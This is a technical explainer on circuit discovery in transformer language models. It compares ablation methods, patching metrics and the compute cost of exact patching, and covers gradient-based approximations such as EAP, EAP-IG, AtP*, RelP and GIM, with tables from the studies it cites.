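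a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between the ablated model and the full model

Replacing a component's output with a constant removes all the information it carries about the individual prompt. Zero and mean ablation also insert constants, so they can't achieve a lower loss than the best constant. Inserting the value from a randomly drawn prompt can't either, because its loss is the average of the losses from many possible values, and an average can't be lower than its lowest term. Any loss these methods add beyond that of the best constant must come from spoofing.

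Most of the alternatives caused much more loss than optimal ablation. For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of the loss with values from randomly chosen prompts, and 11.1% of the loss with zeros. It was 88.9% of the loss with values from a carefully matched corrupted prompt. Such a prompt shares most of its words with the original, so its values conflict little with the rest of the sentence. But those values can also carry useful information about the original, so using them doesn't fully delete the component's contribution.

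The choice of replacement also affected how well the hand-found circuits scored. Under optimal ablation, the best IOI circuit of the same size as Wang's had a loss 29% lower. Under the other methods, automated searches found circuits smaller than Wang's with losses 84–85% lower. Li and Janson argue that the hand-found circuit probably does contain the important components, so a measure on which it scores so poorly is suspect. This argument supports optimal ablation only if the hand-found circuit is close to correct.

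Optimal ablation determines the constant that replaces each ablated component, but the researcher still has to choose the prompts and the loss function. It also limits the choice of discovery method. The best constants depend on which other components are ablated, so ACDC would have to recalculate them for every candidate circuit, which is impractical. Mask learning avoids this by training the constants and the mask together.

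### Prompts, directions and metrics

Even with word replacement, the researcher has to decide which words to replace. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, they missed most of the Name Movers. When they corrupted the first mention and the other name, almost every technique they tried found all three Name Movers. Both are reasonable ways to corrupt an IOI prompt, but they trace different information. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt when exploring, because these show what each component responds to. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend varying everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

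The direction of patching also matters. In the OR example in the previous section, corrupting one head had no effect because the other still worked, but restoring either head in a corrupted run would have revealed its role. In an AND relationship, the output needs both heads, so corrupting either one breaks the output, but restoring one does nothing while the other remains corrupted. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss components.

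The choice of metric can also hide components, especially those that work against the right answer. In Zhang and Nanda's experiment, the corrupted model gave the right name a probability of only 0.03. Restoring a harmful head could therefore lower the probability by at most 0.03, close to the 0.027 drop they required for detection. They missed one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads, which scored −0.022, but detected both when they used the logit difference. They advise against using probability as the metric for this reason.

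The logit difference can also make a damaging patch look helpful. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a corrupted model often gives the wrong answer a much higher logit than the right one, so a patch that merely damages the model can shrink this gap. They suggest using several metrics, which takes little extra computation once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most if the metrics disagree.

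### The same circuits in later tests

Recent studies still use different ablations. *Circuit Condensation* patches in corrupted values, whereas *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces everything outside the circuit with mean values. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also uses mean values, after a stricter test tried early on proved much harder to pass.

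In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested the same circuits with three replacements. Their faithfulness measure subtracts the fully ablated model's score, so their figures can't be compared with Wang's 87%.

| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, found by hand (26 heads) | 96% | 64% | 91% |
| IOI, ACDC (402 edges) | 117% | 89% | 87% |
| IOI, Edge Pruning, a mask-learning method (about 260 edges) | 149% | 100% | 97% |
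| Docstring, ACDC (129 edges) | 73% | 92% | 101% |
| Docstring, ACDC (52 edges) | 99% | 87% | 90% |

The type of ablation changes which circuit looks best. The smaller Docstring circuit matches the model far more closely than the larger one under mean ablation, but the larger one is closer under resample ablation. Edge Pruning's resample score is near-perfect partly because Zhang's team chose the circuit's size using that kind of ablation.

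*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) reports even larger differences. Its method retrains a model slightly so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, and it tests circuits with corrupted values. When Senthil Kumar used mean values instead, Docstring circuits in two models fell to 0% accuracy, but one in a third model still reached 92%.

The choice of replacement does not always matter this much. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared zero and mean ablation across five models and six tasks, and the accuracy drops from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. But this study ablated the circuit itself, only about a tenth of the model's heads and MLPs, whereas a faithfulness test ablates almost everything else. Senthil Kumar's results also suggest that sensitivity to the replacement grows with the number of ablated edges.

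One option is to report how the result depends on the intervention. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) keeps its sets of heads fixed and measures their effects under removal and under patching in both directions. Mueller and colleagues instead pair each prompt in their benchmark with a fixed corrupted version, so that every method is applied to the same contrast.

### Where the distinction breaks down

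The choice of replacement value can change the result for reasons unrelated to the question it defines. Mean and resample ablation over the same set of prompts define nearly the same question, since both are meant to remove what varies between the prompts and keep what is constant. They can still rank two circuits differently, and part of that difference probably comes from spoofing, which has nothing to do with the question.

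The mean also depends on both kinds of setting. Which prompts are averaged defines the question, because a mean over IOI sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, while a mean over ordinary text mostly does not. The number of prompts is a nuisance setting, because a larger sample only makes the estimate of the same mean more accurate.

The circuit often determines the right granularity, component type and token positions for the ablation. Miller and colleagues argue that researchers should test a circuit of edges by ablating edges, and a circuit tied to certain positions by ablating at those positions. Researchers who ablate whole heads instead are testing a different claim from the one they published.

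Changing ACDC's visiting order can sometimes reveal that more than one circuit is sufficient. When either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour, a single run will find only one of them, depending on the order. Either result is correct if the task is to find one sufficient circuit, but incomplete if the task is to find every head that can produce the behaviour.

The number of integration steps is more clearly a nuisance setting. Some gradient methods average the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, and more points approximate the same average better. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses five steps, as Hanna's team recommends. A researcher can double the number and check whether the circuit changes.

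Fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee the same circuit. Senthil Kumar repeated 23 searches with the same procedure and seed, and most gave a circuit of exactly the same size. But one IOI circuit went from 18 edges to 67 when the search was repeated, with about the same accuracy.

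## How does the cost of exact patching grow with model size?

The most exact way to score a model's components is to patch every node or edge in turn, running the model separately for each. The total computation rises steeply with model size because a larger model has more components to patch and each run takes more computation. Researchers can test whether a setting matters by changing it and repeating the circuit search, but only if they have enough computing power.

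### The cost formula

cost of a sweep = components × prompt pairs × cost of one run

cost of one run ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

The second line counts floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. It includes a factor of 2 because a transformer uses nearly every parameter in one multiplication and one addition for each token. It leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which adds little when prompts are short. Each prompt pair also needs one clean and one corrupted run to supply the baseline and the replacement values, but these add little to the thousands of runs needed for patching.

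### Counting the edges

In GPT-2 Small, a head in the first layer receives only the token's starting vector. A head in the last layer receives 144 outputs: the starting vector plus those of 12 heads and one MLP in each of the 11 earlier layers. Adding up these numbers over all 12 layers gives 870. Each layer has 12 heads, and each head has separate query, key and value inputs, so the heads have 870 × 12 × 3 = 31,320 incoming edges. The MLPs add 1,014 and the final output adds 157, for a total of 32,491. (The figure of 32,923 in Conmy and colleagues is higher by exactly three per head, apparently because their software also counts connections inside each head.)

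The same method reproduces the edge counts that Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, give for larger models.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Edges | 1.5 × (total heads)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 12 | 32,491 | 31,104 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 32 | 386,713 | 393,216 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 32 | 1,592,881 | 1,572,864 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 25 | 2,235,025 | 2,160,000 |

The last column is a good approximation because each head has three inputs and, on average, about half of the other heads come before it. The number of edges therefore depends on the number of heads, not directly on the number of parameters. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters but more edges than Llama-3-8B, because it has 1,200 heads and Llama-3-8B has 1,024.

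The count also depends on how the researcher defines the graph. In Llama-3-8B, each group of four heads shares its keys and values. The table still counts three separate inputs for every head, but counting each shared key and value input once would cut the total to about 806,000.

### From GPT-2 Small to Llama-3-8B

The following calculation illustrates how the two factors combine. It assumes 100 prompt pairs of 20 tokens each. (It uses the corrected figure of 124 million parameters for GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI first reported as 117 million.)

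| | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 32,491 | 1,592,881 | 49 |
| Parameters | 124 million | 8 billion | 65 |
| Operations in one run | 5 billion | 320 billion | 65 |
| Operations in the sweep | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.1 × 10¹⁹ | about 3,200 |

A model with 65 times as many parameters therefore needs about 3,200 times as much computation for an exact edge sweep. A sweep over heads and MLPs would need about 440 times as much, because their number rises only from 156 to 1,056.

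Patching finer units takes much more computation. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) considers Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained in 2022. If every MLP neuron at every token position is a separate node, a prompt of 1,024 tokens has 2.7 billion nodes. By the formula, one run on this prompt takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, so a sweep over a single prompt pair would take about 3.9 × 10²³, roughly two thirds of the computation used to train the model. This sweep would cover only nodes, and there would be far more edges between neurons.

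### Measured running times

Wu and Barez look for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt, so they need a new search for each prompt. They report that ACDC took about five hours on an A100 GPU to find a circuit for one IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. Two gradient methods, which estimate all the edge scores together, took less than 10 seconds each. Wu and Barez therefore left ACDC out of their main experiments.

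The operation count explains only part of the five hours. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers of 20 heads, which gives 810,703 edges. Wu and Barez estimate two runs per edge, so ACDC would need up to 1.6 million runs, or about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations with a 20-token prompt. An A100 could in principle do that in about 43 minutes with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Much of the remaining time is probably overhead, because a single short prompt is too little work to keep the GPU busy. The formula is therefore better at predicting how the amount of computation grows than how long a search will take.

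Timings in *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one that studied IOI) also fit the predicted growth. With tau at 0.001, ACDC took 4 minutes 3 seconds on a four-layer model and 99 minutes 18 seconds on GPT-2 Small, which is 24.5 times as long. By Conmy's way of counting, the models have 1,377 and 32,923 edges, so GPT-2 Small has 24 times as many. The larger model's extra computation per run seems to have added little time, probably because neither model is large enough to keep a modern GPU busy.

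### Each setting multiplies the cost

The formula describes one sweep with one set of choices. Averaging over prompts adds what Kramár and colleagues call "a potentially large multiplicative factor", and several other choices multiply the cost again:

- **Token positions.** Patching each edge separately at each of 20 positions takes 20 times as many runs. (The Chinchilla figure already includes positions.)
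- **Ablation.** Each replacement value needs its own sweep, because the model has to run again with the new values.
- **Threshold.** ACDC, unlike a sweep, needs a new search for each threshold.
- **Metric.** ACDC also needs a new search for each metric, because the metric decides which edges it deletes.

Wang and Yang's team followed Conmy's evaluation, which used 21 thresholds between 0.001 and 3.16. Testing each threshold with three kinds of ablation and two metrics would take 126 searches. At 99 minutes each, the searches would occupy a GPU for almost nine days, for one task in a model from 2019. The true time would be shorter, because 99 minutes is the time for a search at the lowest threshold. Barez and colleagues explain that ACDC tests the edges into a node only if it has kept an edge out of that node, so a higher threshold leaves fewer edges to test. Repeating the searches to check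 whether each circuit is stable would add time that this estimate doesn't include.

### Why more GPUs do not help ACDC much

An ordinary sweep is easy to divide among machines. Each test patches one edge in an otherwise intact model, so no test depends on another. A researcher with 1,000 GPUs could split the edges evenly among them and finish almost 1,000 times faster than with one.

ACDC cannot test edges in parallel because each test depends on the earlier deletions, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also notes. Additional GPUs can split up the prompts within a test, speed up a single run or run searches at other thresholds, but they cannot start a test before the earlier ones finish. If each test took 20 milliseconds (an invented figure), testing every edge in Llama-3-8B would take almost nine hours, however many GPUs were available.

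Testing several edges at once would shorten the chain of tests, but it would also change the algorithm. In the earlier OR example, ACDC keeps one of the two heads because it tests them one after the other. If it tested both in the same batch, it could delete both.

### Engineering that lowers the cost

Researchers have made exact patching faster by running each test more efficiently, by using less precise arithmetic and by testing fewer components.

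Miller and colleagues released AutoCircuit, a software library that speeds up the patching itself. Joseph Miller explains the method in *How To Do Patching Fast* (2024). Earlier software patched edges by inserting a separate function, called a hook, wherever it had to change a value, so patching many edges was slow. AutoCircuit instead works as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every node's output in a table.
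2. Run it on the clean prompt and build a second table of the outputs as they appear.
3. At each node's input, subtract the second table from the first, multiply the differences by a mask that is 1 for patched edges and 0 for the rest, and add the result to the input.

A node's input is a sum, so adding the difference between the new term and the old one gives the exact patched value. The GPU handles all the edges into a node in one operation, so patching 10,000 edges takes no longer than patching ten.

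AutoCircuit also saves computation by reusing the outputs of layers that haven't changed. When ACDC tests edges into layer 10, for example, the outputs of the earlier layers stay the same. Because most edges lead into later layers, testing an edge requires recomputing only about a third of the model on average.

Miller's team compared AutoCircuit with the official ACDC software on a two-layer model with half a million parameters. AutoCircuit was much faster, and its running time did not depend on how many edges ACDC kept. The team showed the result as a graph and gave no overall speedup figure. Miller cautions that the comparison overstates the benefit of the patching method alone, because it includes the gain from reusing earlier layers. He expects a similar ratio on larger models but found ACDC too slow to measure it fully on GPT-2. The patching method loses no accuracy, but it needs memory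 for both tables. For Llama-3-8B, each table would hold about 87 million numbers for every 20-token prompt.

Wang and Yang's team developed PAHQ, which reduces the numerical precision of most of the model. Computers usually store a network's values in 32 bits, and 8-bit values take less memory and allow faster arithmetic. But when the team converted everything to 8 bits, ACDC's score for separating edges in the hand-found IOI circuit from other edges fell from 0.98 to 0.53, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Rounding can erase changes in the output that are smaller than the 8-bit format's smallest step, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, and ACDC's thresholds are often lower than that step. Small differences also disappear when the model adds them to much larger numbers in the residual stream.

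PAHQ therefore keeps 32-bit precision for the head at the start of the edge under test, and uses 8 bits for the other heads and 16 for everything else. It loads the next head's precise weights during the current computation. On GPT-2 Small, this cut the search from 99 minutes 18 seconds to 20 minutes 36 seconds, and memory use from 6.23 to 4.24 gigabytes.

| | Ordinary ACDC | ACDC with PAHQ |
|---|---|---|
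| Recovery of hand-found circuit, IOI | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Recovery of hand-found circuit, Docstring | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Faithfulness, IOI | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Faithfulness, Docstring | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Faithfulness, Greater-Than | 0.95 | 0.91 |

These losses are modest, but they make numerical precision another setting that can change the circuit. Wang, Yang and colleagues also ran PAHQ on models up to GPT-2 XL, where it stayed much closer to the full model than a gradient method did. They couldn't compare it with ordinary ACDC there because ACDC was too computationally demanding to run. They acknowledge that their method does not solve the problem of scale.

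Accelerated Path Patching (*APP*; Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of components to test. The search covers only attention heads, first finding those that affect the output, then the earlier heads that affect those, and so on. Before this search, APP removes heads that look unimportant by a quick score based on weights and activations. The standard version of this score often discarded heads that were active only on the task under study, so APP also uses a version based on the difference between clean and corrupted activations, and keeps every head that either version selects.

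Across four models, this removed 56% of the heads on average and cut the search's computation by 60% to 93%, making it about 2.5 to 15 times faster. The reduction can exceed 56% because the search tests pairs of heads, and keeping 44% of the heads leaves only about 19% of the pairs.

The exact search can't recover a head that the quick score has removed. In GPT-2 Small, when the model was pruned until it performed as well as the full search's circuit, each version of the score retained on average about 86% of the heads that the full search had found. Keeping every head that either version retains should reduce this loss. APP also ignores MLPs, and it adds a setting for how much to prune, on top of the search's two existing thresholds.

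None of these methods changes how compute grows with model size. If APP removes the same share of heads from every model, the number of remaining pairs still rises with the square of the number of heads. Between GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B, the compute needed for an edge sweep grows almost with the square of the parameter count. At that rate, a method five times faster lets a researcher study a model only a little over twice as large with the same compute.

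Slowing this growth requires skipping most of the exact tests. Syed and colleagues suggest running a gradient method first, then applying ACDC to the edges it selects. Kramár and colleagues rank nodes by a gradient estimate and patch only the highest-ranked ones. If the number of nodes to check stays fixed, the number of exact runs does not depend on model size. The result then depends on whether the estimate ranks the important components high enough.

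### Testing sets of components

Sweeps measure one component at a time, but a circuit is a set of components, and the effect of patching two edges together is not generally the sum of their separate effects. The compute needed to measure interactions directly grows very quickly. GPT-2 Small has about 528 million pairs of edges, which is already 16,000 times the number of single edges.

A set of n components has 2ⁿ subsets, since each component is either in or out. The 144 heads of GPT-2 Small alone have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Each additional head doubles the number, so no improvement in hardware could make testing them all possible.

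The number of patches also grows rapidly with model size if each path through the model is tested separately. In each layer of GPT-2 Small, a path can pass through one of 12 heads or skip them, and then pass through the MLP or skip it. That gives 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion, paths from input to output. Miller's team did not test paths separately in their experiments because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

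### Which circuit questions are intractable?

A problem with many possible answers can still be easy if there is a shortcut, such as alphabetical order in a phone book. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether circuit discovery has a comparable shortcut. They studied networks made only of MLPs, with single neurons as the units.

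One of their central problems is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that, with everything else removed, gives the same output as the full network on one given input. They proved that many versions of this problem are NP-hard. If a method could solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time (growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size), it could be used to solve thousands of other problems in polynomial time, which nobody has managed to do. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

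The usual ways around NP-hardness did not help with many of these problems:

- **Restricting the network.** Some hard problems become manageable when one feature, such as the number of layers, is small. Here, shallow networks can be hard as well.
- **Accepting a slightly larger circuit.** Many of the problems stay hard even if the circuit may exceed the smallest possible size by a fixed number of neurons or a fixed factor.
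- **Accepting occasional errors.** Allowing a method to fail on a few networks, or with a small probability, does not make these problems tractable either.

Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input can be even harder. A researcher can check a circuit on one input just by running it. But a circuit that matches the network on a million inputs may fail on the next, so even checking a proposed circuit can be intractable. Adolfi and colleagues see this difference in difficulty as part of the reason some circuits look faithful in experiments but fail elsewhere.

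Some more modest problems are tractable, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which is sufficient for the behaviour and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. A researcher can put the neurons in any order and remove them one by one until the output changes. The neurons present just before the change form the circuit, and the last neuron removed is the one that breaks it. Binary search finds this point faster, with about 14 tests for a network of 10,000 neurons. The result gives a researcher one reliable point of control, but the circuit may contain any number of unnecessary neurons and be almost as large as the original network.

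Adolfi's team also showed how to translate some of the hard problems into standard problems that computer scientists have studied for decades. These are still hard in the worst case, but good heuristics exist for them.

### What worst-case hardness means for trained models

Finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard, so if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can do it for every network. This limit applies to ACDC, which runs in polynomial time because its number of tests grows at most linearly with the number of edges.

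The proof does not show that finding circuits is hard in any particular trained model. The difficult cases may be artificial networks that training would never produce, and real models may have a structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Software routinely solves industrial cases of Boolean satisfiability with millions of variables, even though that problem is NP-hard. Researchers also accept circuits that recover most of a behaviour, whereas Adolfi's central problem requires a circuit to produce exactly the same output as the full model.

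Adolfi's team argue that worst-case analysis is the right place to start when so little is known about the structure of trained networks. They also cite experiments in which discovery methods disagreed with each other or returned unfaithful circuits as a sign that real cases are hard too. This evidence is weaker than the proofs, because mismatched ablations and noisy scores can cause the same failures even when the search is easy.

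The results matter most for claims that a circuit is minimal. Checking that 26 heads are enough to produce a behaviour takes one run per prompt, but showing that no set of 25 is enough requires ruling out every such set. No known method that works for networks in general is much faster than trying each set.

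## What do gradient approximations save, and what do they get wrong?

Exact patching runs the model again for every edge. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, uses the gradient of the metric on the clean prompt to estimate the effect of every patch at once. It takes three passes through the model, regardless of the number of components. But some of the estimates are badly wrong, and most later methods are designed to correct them while staying fast.

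### The approximation

Take one internal value and treat the metric as a function of it. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces this function with its tangent at the clean value:

metric after patching ≈ clean metric + (corrupted value − clean value) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the metric changes as the value changes, measured in the clean run. Subtracting the clean metric from both sides gives the estimate:

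estimated change = (corrupted value − clean value) × gradient

A node's output is a list of numbers, so the method multiplies each number's difference by its gradient and adds up the products. In an invented example, a head outputs (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (1, 3) on the corrupted one, and the gradients are 0.5 and −0.1. The estimated change is (−1 × 0.5) + (2 × −0.1) = −0.7, so patching the head should lower a logit difference of 3.0 to about 2.3. The edge score defined earlier is this change with the sign reversed.

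The estimate would be exact if the metric were a linear function of the value. In a transformer, attention, the MLPs and layer normalisation all make the function nonlinear, so the estimate can be far off when a patch changes a value a lot. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the method for small components such as heads and neurons, and are less sure that it works for whole layers.

### Why three passes are enough

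1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every node's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and store every node's output.
3. Run a backward pass from the metric through the clean run, which gives the gradient for every internal value.

The third step is backpropagation, which developers also use to train neural networks. It starts at the output and works backward, computing each layer's gradients from those of the layer after it, so one pass is enough for the whole model.

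Syed and colleagues show that scoring edges requires no extra passes through the model. A node's input is a sum of earlier nodes' outputs, so a change in any one output changes the input by the same amount. All the edges into a node therefore share one gradient, which the method multiplies by the difference in each earlier node's output to score each edge.

A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the three passes together take about as much as four forward passes. An exact sweep of Llama-3-8B takes about 1.6 million. The number of multiplications between differences and gradients still grows with the number of edges, but in Llama-3-8B these multiplications take about 13 billion operations per token, slightly less than a forward pass.

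Trying other settings also takes little extra compute. A new replacement value requires at most one more forward pass, because the gradients stay the same, and a new metric requires one more backward pass. Testing three replacement values with two metrics therefore takes at most four forward and two backward passes per prompt pair.

Gradient approximations can't use KL divergence from the clean model, the metric that Conmy's team recommended for ACDC. The divergence between the clean model and itself is 0, its lowest possible value, so its slope there is zero and every edge scores zero.

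### Edge attribution patching

Syed's team combined these edge scores with their top-k rule and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). In 2023 they compared it with ACDC on IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, counting how many edges each method recovered from the circuits found by hand and how many other edges it included. Over the full range of thresholds, EAP did best on two of the tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did best on the third.

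The result was surprising because EAP only approximates the kind of measurement ACDC makes, and the approximation was poor. On Docstring, where the model was small enough for exact patching, EAP's estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact scores and were about twice as large as the true effects. The worst errors that Syed and colleagues examined were on edges from the model's starting vectors. When they ran ACDC on the edges EAP had selected, the combination recovered the hand-found circuit better than EAP alone.

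Recovering a hand-found circuit is also a weak test. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found IOI circuit and found that its faithfulness was 0%. The corresponding circuit for Greater-Than had a faithfulness of 51%.

### Saturation

Kramár and colleagues identified two ways attribution patching misses important components. One is saturation, which happens when the clean value lies on a flat part of a curve and the corrupted value lies elsewhere on it.

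The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), is a good example because it rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. It also occurs in attention heads. If a patch changes one key, the attention paid to that position is a sigmoid function of the match between the key and the query.

Suppose the patch moves the input from 6 to −6. The output falls from 0.998 to 0.002, a change of −0.995, so the head stops attending to the position almost completely. But the gradient at 6 is only 0.0025, and the estimated change is

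−12 × 0.0025 = −0.03

The estimate is about 34 times too small, and a threshold would probably remove the edge.

The remedy is to measure the gradient at several points between the two values. If we divide the path into five equal parts and take the midpoint of each, the gradients are:

| Input | Gradient |
|---|---|
| 4.8 | 0.008 |
| 2.4 | 0.076 |
| 0 | 0.250 |
| −2.4 | 0.076 |
| −4.8 | 0.008 |

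Their average is 0.0837, and −12 × 0.0837 = −1.00, which is very close to the true change.

Hanna and colleagues combined this technique, called integrated gradients, with EAP to make EAP-IG. EAP-IG blends the starting vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. It also makes KL divergence usable, because the model's output on a blend differs from its output on the clean prompt.

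The new setting is the number of steps, and running time grows in proportion to it. Hanna's team use five, which makes EAP-IG about five times slower than EAP. Their formula evaluates the gradient at the end of each step instead of the midpoint. In the sigmoid example, this gives −0.98 with five steps and would give −1.51 with two. In their experiments, two steps produced unfaithful circuits on Greater-Than, while every larger number they tried worked about equally well on the three tasks they checked.

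A simpler method, which averages the gradients from the clean and corrupted prompts with no blends in between, did almost as well. EAP-IG beat it on only one of six tasks. The simpler method would fail in the sigmoid example, where both ends are flat, so its results here may mean that most of the important edges in these tasks are saturated at no more than one end.

EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits on all six tasks, but EAP-IG's scores were inaccurate. They correlated with exact scores above 0.8 on every task, more strongly than EAP's did, but their typical error was barely smaller. Over the full list of edges, EAP's ranking was closer to the exact one. EAP-IG's was closer only among roughly the top 50 edges, which may be why its circuits worked better. On IOI, with logit difference as the metric, circuits from exact scores quickly passed 80% faithfulness, while those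 from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60%.

Blending the prompts in equal steps does not change every internal value by equal amounts, so *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) weights each gradient by how far the value moved in that step. *EAP-GP* (2025) changes the path, using gradients to choose the intermediate points. This needs about five times as much computation per step as EAP-IG and does not always help. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared the two methods on IOI and Greater-Than in an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one, and EAP-IG did better in all four cases. In the ordinary model on IOI, the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size was 0.87 for EAP-IG and −0.97 for EAP-GP.

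### Cancellation and AtP*

The second failure is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later components. When these effects have opposite signs, a small error in one can cause a large relative error in the total. For example, suppose a head raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, so its total effect is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

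Kramár and colleagues correct both failures in a method they call AtP*.

One correction for saturated attention is to recompute the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, then multiply the change in the weights by the gradient of the output metric with respect to those weights. In the sigmoid example, this uses the true change of −0.995 and approximates only the rest of the model. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

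GradDrop addresses cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect raises the estimate for the head to 1.00. GradDrop then averages the absolute values of all these estimates, so a single large one is enough to keep the head from looking unimportant. Reusing intermediate results can cut the computation for these extra passes by almost half.

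GradDrop is less useful when scores are averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to occur on particular prompts and averaging already removes much of the problem. Kramár's team recommend the full method for a single prompt pair. For a dataset, they recommend only the attention correction when scoring attention components, and plain attribution patching when scoring neurons.

### Checking the estimates

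Researchers can use AtP* to rank components and then patch the highest-ranked ones exactly, as Kramár's team do. The exact patching corrects the scores of any of these components whose importance AtP* overestimated.

Components that the gradient estimate ranks too low are harder to find. The AtP* paper compared methods by how many forward passes they needed to find and verify the components with the largest true effects, in models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching did better than the alternatives it tested, such as patching components in blocks and then searching the blocks with the largest effects. AtP* found some important components that plain attribution patching ranked far too low.

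They also devised a test for what remains hidden:

1. Set aside the components that AtP* ranks highest, for example the top 1,024.
2. Patch many random subsets of the others.
3. For each component, compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't.
4. Use a statistical test to find the largest effect that a missed component could plausibly have.

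If a component had an effect of 0.5, the subsets that contain it should differ from the others by about 0.5 on average. The result is an upper bound on the size of a missed effect at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%, and more samples usually tighten it. A researcher can then decide whether an effect of that size would matter.

The test assumes that the effects of patching several components roughly add up, which is not true of redundant components. It also covers only the effect of patching each component alone. A dormant backup head has no effect when patched alone, so the test would not count it as missed.

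### Changing the backward pass

Other methods keep the three passes but replace the ordinary gradient. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique first developed to explain image classifiers. These rules treat part of each non-linear step as a constant.

GPT-2's MLPs, for example, use a function called GELU, which multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. At an input of −2, the factor is 0.023 and the output is −0.046. Patching the input to 0 raises the output by 0.046. The ordinary gradient at −2 is −0.085, so it predicts a fall of 0.17, which is in the wrong direction and almost four times too large. RelP holds the factor fixed and predicts a rise of 2 × 0.023 = 0.046. (The prediction is exact here because the patched value is 0. For other values it is an approximation.)

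Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured each method's correlation with exact patching over 100 IOI prompts. Each cell lists plain attribution patching first and RelP second.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.75 → 0.97 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.74 → 0.85 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.23 → 0.55 |

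RelP corrected the MLP estimates almost completely in both GPT-2 models. The improvement was much smaller in Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models tested, so the method may not scale as well as the GPT-2 results suggest. In a separate test, RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps. RelP adds a new setting, the choice of rules, which depends on the model's architecture.

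Edin, Christensen and colleagues introduced Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025, revised 2026). They start from a kind of redundancy within one attention head. Suppose a head gives half its attention to each of two positions that carry the same information. If a patch reduces attention to one position, attention to the other rises and the head's output stays the same. The gradient is therefore close to zero for both positions, even though the head needs at least one of them.

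GIM makes three changes to the backward pass:

- **Temperature.** It computes the attention gradients as if attention were spread more evenly. Suppose the two positions have attention scores of 6 and a third, with different information, has a score of 0. The third normally receives 0.1% of the attention, but at GIM's temperature of 2 it receives 2.4%. Shifting attention away from either of the first two then changes the output more, so their gradients no longer vanish.
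- **Layer normalisation.** It treats the rescaling factor as a constant, so that the other components do not appear to grow when one shrinks.
- **Products.** It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two values that depend on the same input. If an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180. Setting the input to 0 removes all 180, but the ordinary gradient predicts a change of 360 because it counts the input's contribution twice.

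On MIB, the benchmark by Mueller's team, GIM scored much higher than earlier gradient methods on circuit performance, averaged over 11 combinations of model and task.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 (0.5B) | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 (0.5B) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 1.56 |
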